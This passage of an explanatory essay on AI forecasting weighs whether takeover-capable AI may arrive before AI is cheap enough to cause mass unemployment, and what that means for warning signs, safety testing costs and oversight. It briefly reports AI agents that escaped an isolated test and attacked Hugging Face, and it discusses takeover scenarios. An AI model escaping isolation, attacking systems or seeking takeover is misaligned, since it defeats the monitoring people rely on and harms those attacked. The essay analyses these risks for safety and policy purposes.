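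Half a year is much less than any company would need to replace its staff. However, Greenblatt forecast what AI will be able to do, not what it will cost or when employers will use it. The difference between two median dates is also not a forecast of the time between the events. One commenter, who works with AI in industry, expected "a year or ten" to pass between AI being able to do most remote work and AI doing it. Greenblatt replied that progress might speed up so much that AI would go from cheap software engineering to abilities far beyond any person's within one or two years.

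Greenblatt also estimated the cost of the first AI as good as top human experts. In his scenario, it arrives in about three years, when a leading company has $15 million worth of computing an hour. Each copy costs $3,000 an hour to run, ten times the pay of an expert who earns $300 an hour, so the company could run 5,000 copies at once. Because AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, these copies would do the work of about 20,000 people. He called this a low-effort calculation, and the tenfold cost is an assumption.

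Greenblatt expected the number of people that such AI could match to grow more than 20-fold a year. His example was OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, which came out about a year and a half after GPT-4 and was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable overall. He admitted that he had picked a striking example, but he also expected the costliest uses of inference to be inefficient, and so to get cheaper especially fast. At 20-fold a year, AI that cost ten times the wage would match it after about nine months. If remote-work AI also started at ten times the wage and appeared half a year before takeover-capable AI, it would match the wage about three months after takeover-capable AI arrived. Greenblatt did not combine the two estimates in this way, and small changes to either one would reverse the order.

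His more important point is that abundant AI and very capable AI may arrive together. By the time a company can afford huge numbers of copies that match the best experts, it may also be able to run a few copies of something much better. The takeover argument could then hold even if human-level AI is not dangerous, because the danger would come from the more capable, expensive system. That system would appear just as cheap human-level AI was starting to reach employers.

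A takeover could also come before mass unemployment when AI is cheap. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI becomes very good at coding and AI research while it is still far from able to do most jobs. Ten million AI researchers improve one another in a data center, and within a year there are 300 million that are smarter than people. Meanwhile, daily life outside has changed little and few people have lost their jobs. Ten million copies could not run on existing chips unless each one was cheap, so the danger comes first in this scenario because of fast progress, not high running costs. 80,000 Hours also describes a slower scenario, in which growing chip and robot production transforms the economy over 5 to 20 years. In that case, automation would be well under way before anyone faced a superintelligent system.

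### What would an expensive period mean for warning?

Ord sees an advantage in human-level AI that costs more than human workers, because developers could show it to policymakers, and safety researchers could study it, before it transformed society. He adds that a system that reaches human level through extra inference might think more slowly than a person, whereas Amodei expects AI to think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. People would find it easier to follow what a slower system was doing.

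Studying a dangerous AI that is expensive to run would cost far less than replacing workers with it, but rare behavior would still be expensive to find. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs with no misbehavior. If each run took ten hours at $1,000 an hour, the test would cost $30 million. Testing how large groups of copies behave could cost more. Running 1,200 agents for the six days of the Hugging Face attack would cost about $173 million at the same hourly price. A leading developer or a government could afford such tests, but most universities and independent research groups could not.

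Like Wiblin's similar suggestion, this is reassuring only if a takeover needs a great many copies. Otherwise, researchers who run the system to study it are already running enough copies for it to attempt one. They would have to rely on isolation and monitoring, and isolation can fail, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test.

If developers keep their most expensive models in-house to train better ones, outsiders might also not know there is anything to study. Ord warns that policymakers and the public could not try those systems, so they would have less reason to support new rules. The EU's AI Act would not help, because it requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. Ord therefore favors making companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

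The Erdős problems show that an outside measurement of AI's mathematical ability can become out of date within two months. When Epoch AI published its first results on September 1, Astra had solved five of the 68 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by October 29, many through a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI.

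Job losses are a warning that anyone can see. If employers start replacing workers two years before AI becomes dangerous, governments have two years in which voters, unions and newspapers are all demanding action. If AI becomes dangerous while it is still too expensive to replace workers, employment figures look normal and people who predict disaster are easy to dismiss. Christiano's view implies that the first warning will be hard to miss, because he expected extremely powerful AI to appear in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people are probably already alarmed.

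Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much such alarm would achieve. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which everyone could see and which spread in fairly predictable waves. He complained that regulators still kept to their usual pace, and that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Losing the warning would matter less if governments were going to ignore it anyway.

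Employment figures might also mislead people if mass automation comes before dangerous AI. If wages rise at first in the jobs that AI cannot do, as 80,000 Hours expects, the early stage of automation could look like an economic boom. Unemployment would then rise only after AI had taken over much of the work, perhaps too late to serve as a warning.
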